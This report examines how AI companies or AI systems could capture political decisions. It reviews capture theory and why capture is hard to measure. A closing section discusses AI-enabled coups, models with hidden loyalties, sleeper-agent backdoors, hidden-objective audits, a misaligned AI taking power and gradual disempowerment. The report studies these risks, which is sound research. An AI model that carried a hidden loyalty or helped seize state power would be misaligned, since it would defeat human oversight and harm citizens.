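# Political capture by AI systems and AI companies: routes, evidence and measurement

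## What political capture is and how it could be detected

Political capture occurs when one party, the captor, intentionally redirects public decisions away from the public interest and towards its own, either repeatedly or lastingly. The idea grew out of the study of American regulatory agencies. In the 1950s the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein wrote about agencies that had come to share the outlook of the businesses they supervised. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. The OECD's *Preventing Policy Capture* (2017) extends the idea from regulators to any public decision that a particular interest repeatedly steers in its favour.

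AI adds new features to this old problem. The companies that build the most capable systems know more about them than the officials who might regulate them. Some of these companies also run the chatbots or platforms through which voters learn about politics. An AI system might also conceivably come to pursue political ends that nobody gave it. Whether any of this amounts to capture is an empirical question, and the terms need careful definition because it is easy to claim more than the evidence supports.

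### Influence and capture

Someone has political influence when a public decision would have been different without their action. Suppose a food agency drafts a labelling rule, a bakers' association points out that shops would have to label every loose bread roll, and the agency adds an exemption. If the agency would otherwise have kept its draft, the bakers had influence, and they probably improved the rule. The OECD's *Corporate influence in competition policymaking* (2025) treats this kind of engagement as normal and useful, since it gives officials technical knowledge they lack.

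Influence is disproportionate when one party affects decisions far more than others with as much at stake. A tax advisory group in which most members work for large companies is a typical example, and the OECD notes concern about such groups on both tax and climate policy. Disproportionate influence alone does not make the outcome bad, because the dominant company may happen to want what is good for the public.

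Regulatory capture is political capture of the rules or agency that govern the captor's own industry. The standard American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now defunct agency that controlled entry to the airline business. A Justice Department official told a Senate hearing in 1975 that such agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they regulated.

Stigler and his followers worried mostly about rules that keep new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe a different pattern, corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or get an agency to stop enforcing them. Both patterns are possible in AI. An established company that asks for licensing may want to shut out smaller rivals, and a company that fights every proposed rule may want to escape costs it ought to bear. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in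 *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, observe that most commentators on AI use "regulatory capture" only in Stigler's sense, and that some corporate accusations of capture, such as those by the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, seem to serve the accuser. A self-serving accusation may still be correct, and any accusation needs the same proof, whichever side makes it.

State capture extends to the basic laws and rules of a state. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, in *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), developed the concept from the former Soviet bloc, where governments were redistributing property and rewriting market rules at the same time, and some firms paid politicians and officials to write those rules in their favour. Administrative corruption, such as bribing an inspector to overlook a violation, distorts how a law is applied without changing the law.

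The evidence came from a 1999 survey of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries, which asked managers whether private payments to parliament, the executive, the courts, the central bank or political parties had directly affected their business. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's submission to South Africa's official inquiry into state capture, reports that in high-capture countries the firms that made such payments grew more than twice as fast as other firms. The business sector as a whole in those countries grew at somewhat less than half the rate of the sector in low-capture countries. This is consistent with a few firms gaining at everyone else's expense, though the survey cannot rule out that fast-growing firms simply had more money to pay with. Hellman and Kaufmann also came to count some legal conduct, such as lobbying and campaign finance, as a possible means of state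 capture, reasoning that the people who shape the rules also decide what is illegal.

### Who the captor might be

Most writing on capture is about capture by an industry. For AI, that industry includes the developers and the cloud companies, hardware suppliers and trade associations around them. Investors are worth treating separately, because a fund with stakes in dozens of AI firms may want different laws from those any one firm wants, and it can spend its own money on elections.

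Governments and factions can be captors too. In *State Capture Matters*, Kaufmann (2024) notes that scholars now include state leaders, politicians and parties among possible captors, whereas his early work concentrated on powerful private firms. He cites the South African scandal around the Gupta family and former president Jacob Zuma as a case that investigators approached as state capture. A ruling faction that used very capable AI systems under its control to get around courts or elections would fit this broader definition.

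In all these cases, a company, government or person (the operator) controls the AI system and decides what it is for. An AI system could also seek political power for its own aims, against its operator's wishes or without its operator's knowledge. Carpenter and Moss wrote their definition for industries but allow that other interests, such as labour unions, can capture a regulator, so the same logic could apply to an AI system. Intent would be harder to prove for an AI system than for a company, where investigators can look for memos, budgets and emails. They would have to show that the system steered towards the political result, and rule out two other explanations. The operator may have told it to, in which case the operator is the captor, or its training may have left it with a political lean that nobody intended and that serves no goal. A chatbot with such a lean could shift votes, but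 this would be political influence without a captor.

### Five routes of influence

Wei and colleagues list fifteen mechanisms by which companies affect policy, from campaign donations to flooding officials with paperwork. Most work through money, information or control of communication channels. The list describes companies operating within an intact political system, and it largely omits two other routes to capture, economic dependence and direct seizure of power.

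Some of the money in American politics flows through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs have to report their donors, but a donor may be a non-profit group that keeps its own funders secret. Money also pays for lobbying, which companies and lobbying firms disclose in quarterly federal reports of how much they spent or earned and on which subjects. These reports do not give the position the lobbyist took, so a large sum beside the name of a bill could reflect support, opposition or a request to change one clause.

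Information can be a means of capture because officials depend on outsiders for facts. According to the OECD, tobacco companies funded research through third parties, hid their part in it and called for "more research" to delay regulation. Milder forms include choosing which data to release and framing problems for officials.

Much of this information reaches US agencies through notice-and-comment rule-making, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes. Congress passes broad statutes and leaves agencies to turn them into specific rules. The agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, and must consider them before issuing the final version. Most agencies post the proposals and comments on a public website, regulations.gov, so researchers can compare what each party asked for with what the agency did. This makes rule-making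 unusually open to study, whereas private meetings leave no comparable record.

Control of communication channels means power over what other people see, whether through a newspaper, a social network or a chatbot. It can influence voters without any contact with an official, and the channel's owner often holds the records that would reveal it.

Economic dependence is harder to spot. A government that runs its tax office on one company's AI system, or counts on that company's data centres for jobs and revenue, has a reason to avoid offending it, so the company may never need to make a threat. Direct seizure means taking power by force, or by controlling systems the state needs to function, without persuading or paying people in office. Some writers argue that advanced AI would make this easier.

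It also matters which level of government makes a decision. Under federal preemption, a national law or order overrides state laws on the same subject. Carpenter and Moss describe how, in the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies issued rulings that stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks and federal savings institutions. They treat preemption as one way corrosive capture can work. It can let a company that dislikes state rules lobby in Washington instead of in all fifty states. But a uniform national rule can also be better than different rules in each state, so a company's support for preemption is weak evidence of capture.

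### What a claim of capture has to establish

A claim of capture by any route requires evidence of four things: a resource, a contact, a decision and a public harm. Imagine that an AI company dislikes a state bill on safety testing. Its lobbying budget is the resource, and a meeting between its lobbyist and the committee chair is the contact. The decision counts only if the chair drops the testing requirement and would otherwise have kept it. The public is harmed only if the requirement's benefits would have exceeded its costs. When a company's influence comes from controlling communication channels, the contact may be with voters, and when it comes from economic dependence, the contact may be only an official's awareness of what the company could withdraw. Spending reports can establish the resource, and diaries or comment files sometimes establish the contact. The decision and the harm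 are much harder to establish. If either is missing, there may still be influence but not capture. Wei and colleagues exclude both bad policy made without industry involvement and industry involvement that leaves the public interest intact.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-editor David Moss set out what they call the gold standard for a diagnosis. Whoever claims capture should provide:

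- a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one clear enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong
- a shift of policy away from that public interest and towards the industry's interest
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Intent is the most important part of the definition and also the most contestable. Carpenter and Moss include it because an industry can benefit from a rule through bureaucratic drift, coincidence or error, or because a rule that serves the public also suits some firms. Stigler had instead inferred a law's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

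The evidence usually offered for capture can be thin. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would incline to the railroads' view. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted capture. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closer to their standard than any other American case, but that even there, proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy remains elusive.

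A test this strict will miss real cases, as Carpenter and Moss concede. They accept this because they judge false diagnoses to be more common at present. The test works least well for what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's assumptions through shared backgrounds, friendships and regard for its status. The test can be met if AI companies set out to cultivate officials in this way and policy suffers, but not if the officials pick up the same views because everyone involved went to the same universities. The public is no better off in the second case, so failure to meet the test is weak evidence that policy is sound.

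Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public still gains on balance, and strong when the public would do better with no regulation or with a complete replacement. They suspect that some weak capture is very common. In AI policy, capture is therefore a reason to abolish a rule only when it is strong, although people often argue that any captured rule should be abolished.

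### Why measurement is hard

The decision link depends on what officials would have decided if the influencer had not acted. The OECD, citing the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, notes that nobody can normally observe this counterfactual. Researchers therefore use stand-ins, most commonly the agreement between what a company asked for and what it got. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter (2014) warns that such agreement has other explanations, including ordinary representation and a real overlap between the public's interest and the industry's. A company may also ask only for what it already expects to get, which would make a weak lobbyist look strong.

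Records of who lobbies whom are also a poor guide to capture. Lobbyists often spend their time on legislators who already agree with them, and one theory holds that they mainly supply these allies with research, drafting and political intelligence. If so, the allies would have voted the company's way anyway, and comparing the votes of lobbied and unlobbied members would overstate the effect of lobbying. Lobbying would instead affect how hard the allies worked on the bill, which roll calls do not record. Foster (2021) argues in *Testing theories of lobbying* that whether firms lobby allies or opponents is ambiguous evidence, so the pattern of contacts cannot by itself show whether lobbyists inform politicians or trade favours with them.

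Capture can also keep laws from passing, which is hard to detect because a bill that dies before a hearing produces no vote, and an idea that a legislator quietly drops may not even produce a text. Carpenter and Moss discuss a related case, the American workplace standard for cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they had complied with it, and he inferred that they valued the barrier it created for newcomers. He may be right, but Carpenter and Moss reply that a law can also stay unchanged because of inertia, broad public support, or the difficulty of getting any change past the filibuster, both chambers of Congress and the presidential veto. Similarly, if a company wants no AI law and none passes, an outside observer can't tell whether the company's influence or ordinary congressional deadlock was the cause.

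People also disagree about what the public interest is. Some would infer it from the repeated choices of democratic majorities, others from calculations of total welfare, and Carpenter and Moss decline to choose between them. In a ProMarket essay, Carpenter suggests a workable benchmark, which is to compare what an agency does with the purposes written into statutes. This helps less before a statute exists, and much of the fight over AI is about whether to pass one. Wei and colleagues likewise leave open which outcomes should count as capture of AI policy, because the goals of AI regulation are contested and sometimes conflict. Two people could agree on every fact about who lobbied for a licensing rule and still disagree about whether it was captured, because one cares most about preventing catastrophic accidents and the other about open competition.

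The OECD suggests that officials watch conduct more than outcomes. They can check whether a company disclosed its funding of research, whether it supplied misleading data and whether smaller interests had equal access. Conduct is much easier to observe, and officials can act on it before a decision is final. But it is a less reliable sign of harm, since a company may lobby aggressively for a good policy, and fully disclosed lobbying can still lead to rules that favour a few firms.

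## Theories of how industries win influence over policy

Economists and political scientists have several explanations for how industries turn their resources into favourable policy. In some, politicians exchange policy for votes and money. In others, influence depends on what officials know, on the staff time of friendly legislators, or on a government's need for private investment. These explanations have different implications for AI, where expertise, computing capacity and growth are concentrated in a few firms.

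### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of voters

Suppose a rule gives five firms $80 million each and costs 100 million consumers $5 each. The country loses $100 million overall. But each consumer has little reason to fight over $5, while any one of the firms would profit even if it paid for a $30 million campaign alone to get the rule passed.

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that each member of a group has a reason to leave the work of a campaign to others, because everyone in the group benefits from its success whether or not they contributed. Olson concluded that a large group will not act on its common interest, even if its members agree unanimously, unless someone coerces them or offers a separate reward that only contributors get. Small groups can act voluntarily, but they usually contribute less than would be best for the group as a whole, and their largest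 members tend to contribute more than their share.

His best evidence came from farmers. Early members of the Farm Bureau, which became the largest American farm organisation, got technical publications and priority access to a government-funded adviser. An agreement then limited the help these advisers could give the organisation. Membership fell from 466,000 in 1921 to 163,000 in 1933, although the Bureau was winning more legislation for farmers in those years. The 1920s were hard for farmers, which could explain some of the fall. But the Illinois Bureau, which sold some of its insurance only to members, had a tenth fewer members than the Iowa Bureau in 1925 and twice as many by 1933.

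Olson thought that a single industry does well on matters peculiar to it, because it is normally the only organised force there, and less well on questions that divide the nation, where it meets organised labour and other large groups. He did not think that business as a whole had disproportionate power. If he is right, AI developers should do best on points few people follow, such as how a law defines the models it covers, and worse on jobs or children's safety. If they won just as often against organised opposition, his account would be missing something important. Some groups that lobby on AI depend on large donations. Their existence is weak evidence for or against his theory, because Olson thought it was not much use for studying philanthropic organisations.

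### Regulation as something an industry acquires

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler listed four favours that industries seek from government: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitutes or encourage complementary products, and price-fixing. He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control of entry, and usually to prefer it to cash, since a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry if refiners had not had to share it with every new refiner.

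In return for these favours, the industry gives a political party the votes and resources it needs, with resources including campaign contributions and jobs for party workers. A representative who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined opponents, while the voters who benefit barely notice.

Stigler tested the idea on truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. States tended to allow heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks, where roads were better, and where railroad hauls were longer and so less threatened by trucks. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the railroad. These limits are hard to explain without the railroads' influence. The national pattern is weaker evidence,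 because states with long rail hauls are also large and sparsely populated, and might have allowed heavy trucks anyway. In a second test, on occupational licensing, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, which Stigler blamed on his crude data.

If Stigler's theory is right, established AI developers should support licensing or expensive mandatory testing that smaller rivals would struggle to afford. An exemption for small developers would make the law a poor barrier to entry, but it would not refute the theory, because Stigler noted that small firms have more influence in politics than in markets. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%. It would be stronger evidence against the theory if large developers spent heavily to defeat rules that would hurt their smaller rivals most.

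Other industries have often opposed regulation. *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) collects essays by admirers and critics, several of whom dispute Stigler's claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Carpenter points out that the drug companies with the most to gain from the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 fought both. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, recalls that carmakers strenuously opposed a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, adds that Stigler's theory can't easily explain why so many American price and entry controls, including those on trucking and airlines, disappeared in the 1970s and early 1980s.

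Sam Peltzman, an economist who had extended Stigler's theory, served in 1971 on a committee that wanted to let trucks and railroads compete more freely. Truckers and their union lobbied against the plan, and Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, had it killed. Ford revived the idea as president in 1975, and the committee's whole agenda became law within about five years. Peltzman attributes the change to inflation and the mounting cost of railroad losses, which made the old arrangement politically unsustainable. He concludes that industries often resist new regulation but then play a large part in running it. If AI follows this pattern, a company could publicly oppose a bill and still greatly influence the rules an agency later writes under it.

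### What politicians charge

In Stigler's account one group wins. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, showed that a politician who wants support will rarely give any group everything. Let M be the politician's support, which falls as the regulated price p rises and rises with the industry's profit π. Profit in turn depends on the price. The politician does best at the price where

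(support gained per dollar of profit) × (extra profit from a small price rise) = support lost among consumers from that rise.

At the price that maximizes the industry's profit, the profit curve is flat, so a small price cut costs the industry almost nothing and still wins the politician support from some consumers. The politician will therefore always set the price below the one the industry prefers, unless consumers don't react to price at all. The same reasoning applies if p stands for how lax a safety rule is instead of for price. We would then expect AI companies to get rules that are weaker than the public wants but stricter than the companies would choose.

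Almost any compromise fits that description, so Peltzman's predictions about change over time are a better test. Growing demand or falling costs give politicians more to share out, which makes regulation more attractive and should shift it towards consumers. Slumps should shift it back towards producers. If lawmakers loosened AI rules during an industry boom and tightened them in a slump, that would be the opposite of what Peltzman's model predicts.

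Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman made the terms of the trade explicit in *Protection for Sale* (1994), a theory of tariffs that applies to other policies too. The government chooses the policy that maximises

G = C + aW

where C is the contributions it receives, W is the total welfare of everyone in the country, including the firms, and a is the weight it puts on welfare relative to contributions. Each organised group tells the government how much it would contribute under each possible policy.

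Suppose a weak rule on AI would give firms 10 and cost the public 14, a net welfare loss of 4. If the government gives welfare a weight of a relative to contributions, the firms must contribute at least 4a to make up for that loss. They will pay no more than 10, so they can get the rule only if a is below 2.5. If a is 1, they pay 4 and keep 6, but if a is 3, they would have to pay 12, so the rule fails.

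The example also shows why a small donation is poor evidence of small influence. If the rule cost the public 10.5 instead of 14, welfare would fall by only 0.5. With *a* equal to 1, the firms could then buy a benefit of 10 for a contribution of 0.5. Contributions measure the compensation the government needs, which can be far less than the policy is worth to the contributor.

Firms find it harder to win a weak rule when its opponents are organised. Suppose people who bear 3 of the public's loss of 14 form a lobby. The firms then have to outbid them too, and can win only if a is below 1.75. If everyone who bears the loss organises, the weak rule fails at any value of a. Susan Dudley, writing in the Lancieri and colleagues collection, describes a similar contest over American internet regulation, in which internet providers opposed utility-style rules for themselves and content companies such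 as Netflix and Amazon supported them. Rival spending by AI companies might cancel out in the same way, but anyone who had not organised would still count only through a.

The model therefore predicts that AI companies will get most from their money where opponents are unorganised and the net harm is small. Evidence that organised contributors did no better, over many AI bills, than unorganised parties with as much at stake would count against it. The size of a, the weight that government gives to welfare relative to contributions, is also an open question. When Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi fitted the model to American trade protection in 1999, they found that the government gave welfare many times more weight than contributions. With a at 50, firms could spend their gain of 10 only on rules that reduced welfare by less than 0.2. Trade may be a poor guide to AI, though, because officials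 are much less sure how much harm a weak AI rule would do. If they believed that the harm to the public was 11 instead of 14, they would see a net loss of only 1, and the firms could win the rule with a as high as 10.

### What officials know, and from whom

Companies thus have a reason to influence what officials believe about costs and risks. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed one way to do this in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, Congress relies on an agency to supervise a firm that knows its own costs. The agency sometimes discovers those costs and can hide what it finds from Congress, but it can't invent a finding.

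Suppose a firm can provide a service at a cost of either 6 or 10. If Congress can't tell which, it has to allow a price of 10 to be sure of getting the service, and a firm whose cost is really 6 keeps the other 4. If an agency discovers that the cost is 6, its silence is worth 4 to the firm, which may offer the agency's officials well-paid jobs later in return. Congress can counter this by rewarding officials for what they uncover. It can also reduce what the firm gains from secrecy, for example by reimbursing its audited costs instead of paying a fixed price, but then the firm has less reason to keep its costs down.

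In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress anticipates that an interest group may bribe an agency to hide evidence, so it designs rules that prevent this. Those rules make regulation less efficient, and an investigator who looked only for bribes would miss that damage. Laffont and Tirole also conclude that a group has more power when it benefits from officials not knowing the truth than when it benefits from them learning it, because an agency can suppress evidence but can't make it up.

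AI developers have this kind of private information. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, monitoring use for illicit requests, and publishing information about a model's risks. If Laffont and Tirole are right, developers will resist disclosure duties more than other duties that cost the same, and legislators who distrust the agency will prefer fixed thresholds and published reports to official discretion. A developer that regularly volunteered damaging test results would be evidence against their model, unless it expected the results to come out anyway.

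Ball also observes that when there are few developers, legal authorities can follow their work relatively easily. A government might manage to place competent inspectors in five companies, but never in five thousand. So although concentration gives firms more private information, it also makes that information easier to uncover. Ball proposes that governments authorise competing private bodies to certify developers who opt in, and that certified developers be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. Those bodies would also depend on what developers tell them, and a developer might choose a lenient one. Ball acknowledges the danger of a race to the bottom and includes safeguards against it.

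Officials can also have too much information. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a weakness of notice-and-comment rule-making. A court may overturn a rule if the agency neglected a significant point in the comments, but commenters face no penalty for sending too much. A company can submit thousands of pages of technical argument, which may change officials' minds and helps it prepare for a lawsuit. Groups with fewer experts drop out, and the agency spends its time answering the company's points. Wagner calls the result information capture, and it can happen even if every page is accurate.

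Wagner's account implies that AI rules will soften most on technical points that only the developers discussed. If short comments from small organisations changed AI rules as often as long submissions from companies did, that would count against the account.

Sunstein's term "epistemic capture" covers a broader case, in which officials believe only part of the truth, or something false, though no one has threatened them or promised them anything. An official who has heard about AI only from people who build it, or only from people who fear it, could be in this position even if none of those people meant to mislead.

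### Help for legislators who already agree

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff's *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) starts from the fact that legislators have more causes than they have time to pursue. A senator's office might split 100 hours equally between AI and housing. A lobbyist who shares the senator's view on AI then offers to match every hour the office spends on it with an hour of research or drafting. The office can now spend 40 hours on AI, get 80 hours of work done on it, and have 60 left for housing. The AI bill advances faster, although the senator's opinions and votes have not changed.

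A legislator who opposes a lobbyist's aims has no use for the lobbyist's help with research, so Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to concentrate on their strongest allies. Those allies benefit without being bribed. The help still distorts the legislature as a whole, because members whose causes have no wealthy backers have to do all their own research, and their bills move more slowly.

Technical help should be especially valuable on AI, because few congressional offices have staff who can draft a testing requirement. If Hall and Deardorff are right, AI companies and the groups that want to regulate them will both spend most of their effort on members who already agree with them, and the better-funded side's bills will get further without any change in members' positions. Their theory would be wrong about AI if lobbyists spent most of their time on undecided or hostile members and those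 members then changed their minds. Evidence that lobbyists mainly visit allies would not prove the theory right, for the reason Foster gave.

### Governments that need investment

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has power over policy even without lobbying, because private firms make decisions on which everyone depends, such as where to build and how many people to hire. A government can encourage firms to invest but can't normally order them to, and voters punish governments for a weak economy. Officials therefore give business what it needs before it asks. In a 1982 article, *The Market as Prison*, Lindblom stressed that the punishment for a policy that business dislikes is automatic. A firm that cancels a factory because a new rule has made it unprofitable may have no political purpose, but officials elsewhere will notice the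 loss.

This influence is not capture as this report defines it, because Carpenter's test requires the industry to act with intent. But a company does act with intent when it tells a governor that it will build its data centre in another state unless the governor vetoes a bill.

The strength of this power depends on what the firm can withhold. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied mining and oil companies abroad, observed in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that a company's bargaining position is best before it invests and weakens once it has sunk its money into a mine or a refinery. A data centre can't move either, but its owner can bargain again every few years, when the chips need replacing. Leverage also varies with the type of rule. A developer can avoid one state's taxes or electricity rules by building elsewhere, but if a law covers every model sold to that state's residents, the developer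 can avoid it only by giving up those customers.

The influence an AI company gains from supplying a government depends on how long the government would take to switch suppliers. A government that would need three years, and would have to retrain its staff, has a much stronger reason to keep the company content than one that could switch in a month. Procurement contracts and the availability of substitutes are therefore better evidence of this dependence than lobbying reports.

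The political scientist David Vogel disagreed with Lindblom. American business lost repeatedly in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when Congress passed major environmental and safety laws over its opposition. *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) argues that business is weakest when the public takes prosperity for granted and strongest when people worry about the economy. This pattern resembles Peltzman's prediction and suggests that governments don't always defer to business.

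Lindblom would expect governments that rely on AI investment for much of their growth to regulate AI lightly, whereas Peltzman would expect a growing industry to attract more regulation, and regulation that favours its customers. Lindblom's account would look weak if heavily dependent governments passed strict AI laws as often as others did, and stronger if they passed fewer. In the second case, a researcher would still have to rule out that AI companies had chosen places where voters already disliked regulation.

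### When "capture" becomes an argument against any rule

These theories can seem to be an argument against any AI regulation, whatever its content. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on Olson and Stigler to argue that large technology firms are likely to shape any law written specifically for AI. He would rely mostly on long-standing general law, such as liability for harm and the prohibition of fraud, and let judges adapt it case by case. He may be right about many AI bills, especially ones with high compliance costs and uncertain benefits.

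But the same theories apply to the decision not to legislate. By Olson's reasoning, a small group of firms can organise to block a law as easily as to obtain one. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that frequent litigants can settle the cases likely to set unfavourable precedents and fight the ones they expect to win. A large AI developer would be a frequent litigant, so leaving AI to general law could also favour the industry.

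A rule that gives large firms an advantage is not necessarily bad. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises Peltzman's view that drug approval and the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms impose costs that large firms can bear more easily than small ones, even where such rules do more good than harm overall. Established firms can also gain an advantage without trying to. Carpenter shows that a neutral regulator that is uncertain about new products will rationally trust older companies more because it has more data on them. An AI agency might approve a well-known developer's model faster for the same reason.

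Carpenter has come to doubt whether the word "capture" is worth keeping, because critics so readily apply it to decisions that disappointed them. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Anyone who blames capture for the absence of an AI law should be able to name the bill that would otherwise have passed.

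## Arguments that advanced AI could remove the checks on capture

The theories in the previous section all assume that somebody can resist capture. Consumers can organise, a rival industry can outbid the captor, and an official who dislikes an order can leak it. Some writers on AI argue that much of this resistance works only because rulers and companies need other people's labour. If AI systems did that labour, a captor could ignore many of the people it now has to persuade, pay or fear.

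### Why rulers have needed other people

A state needs soldiers and police to enforce its orders, officials to carry them out and taxpayers to fund them, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out. The coup collapsed within three days. Companies face a milder version of the same constraint. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let it lapse.

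*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) traces much of modern government to states' dependence on their citizens. States that needed educated workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. The paper takes this argument partly from the historian Charles Tilly.

Suppose a government could save 10 a year by scrapping a popular benefit, but keeps it because a general strike in protest would cost 30. If AI systems did most of the country's work, the same strike might cost 4, and the government could go ahead with the cut. Voters could still remove the government, and a court might still block the cut. The argument therefore also depends on elections and courts weakening once people lost their economic and military leverage. Most of the disagreement is about whether that would happen.

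The historical evidence that people hold power because they are needed is mixed. After the Black Death, labour was scarce across Europe. Peasants in the west mostly gained freedom, but landowners in much of the east tightened serfdom, so being needed did not by itself give people power. Conversely, pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and no military service, yet governments are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. A defender of the premise could correctly reply that pensioners live in states whose institutions grew up around workers and soldiers. Elections have not been tested without that background, so we don't know whether they would survive.

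### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) apply the premise to the direct seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They argue that a small group, or even one person, could take control of a state, including an established democracy, by using AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills that matter for taking power, such as strategy and cyber operations. They name three risk factors, each of which would remove a different check.

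A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader personally, whether or not the orders are lawful. Officials and soldiers can resign, leak or refuse, but the leader would not have to worry about these systems doing so. This would not require secrecy, and each replacement could look like an ordinary efficiency measure.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty might appear to serve all its users while favouring one person's interests, without the institution's knowledge. Someone inside the developer could arrange this during training, and the loyalty might pass to later generations if developers use existing systems to build new ones. Some experimental evidence suggests that such a loyalty would be hard to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue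 appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A later Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), is more encouraging. Three of four teams found an objective that the researchers had concealed in a model. The fourth team could only converse with the model and had no access to its internal workings or training data. An outside inspector with the same access as an ordinary customer would therefore be a weak safeguard.

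The third risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. If a few people at one company or agency have a far more capable system than anyone else, their opponents cannot match them. This creates a dilemma for safety policy, because withholding a dangerous model from the public also concentrates its use among insiders. Davidson and colleagues propose that several independent bodies share access to such capabilities and oversee their use. They also want developers to build systems that refuse to help with coups, and to let auditors check those systems for hidden loyalties.

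An obvious objection is that if several companies and states have AI systems of similar quality, anyone who tries to seize power will face opponents with similar tools. This is a good reply to the worry about exclusive access, and it gets stronger as the gap between developers narrows. It is a much weaker reply to the worry about a leader who already commands the army, because that leader needs only to control the systems the army already uses, not to have better AI than rival companies.

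Armed forces also have rules about human control, such as the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. But a department can rewrite its own directive, and a rule that keeps a human in charge doesn't help if that human is attempting the coup. The need for many people to agree protects against a coup, so the number of people whose refusal would stop an operation matters more than whether there is a person somewhere in the chain of command.

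Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect that number to fall slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that organisations adopt a new technology much more slowly than inventors improve it, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. If armies and ministries move at a similar pace, legislators will have years to write safeguards. I expect this to hold best for loyal AI workforces, which depend on wide adoption. Exclusive access doesn't, since one organisation could have a very capable system while everyone else was still running pilots.

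The plotters would also have to trust the AI. A commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that people who use AI to seize power cannot easily have other people keep it in check while they do so, and that this would make it easier for a misaligned system, one with aims its makers did not intend, to take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one who went ahead would make the outcome worse.

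### Institutions that drift away from the public

Kulveit and colleagues describe a path that needs no plotter. They call it gradual disempowerment, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work.
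3. AI that replaces the work weakens both kinds of influence, because people without wages also have less to spend and less to withhold.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others. Companies that profit from automation, for instance, can spend the money on politics and obtain rules that favour more automation.
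6. If all this continues, people eventually cannot change the outcome.

The arguments about the state concern taxes, security and law. A government that raises most of its money from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive. One with automated police and soldiers has less reason to fear mutiny or unrest. If AI systems draft and interpret the laws, citizens may be unable to follow them without an AI system's help. Elections might continue while politicians rely increasingly on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

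Some remedies could weaken the checks further. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people are better off, but they depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because it turns an economic problem into a political one.

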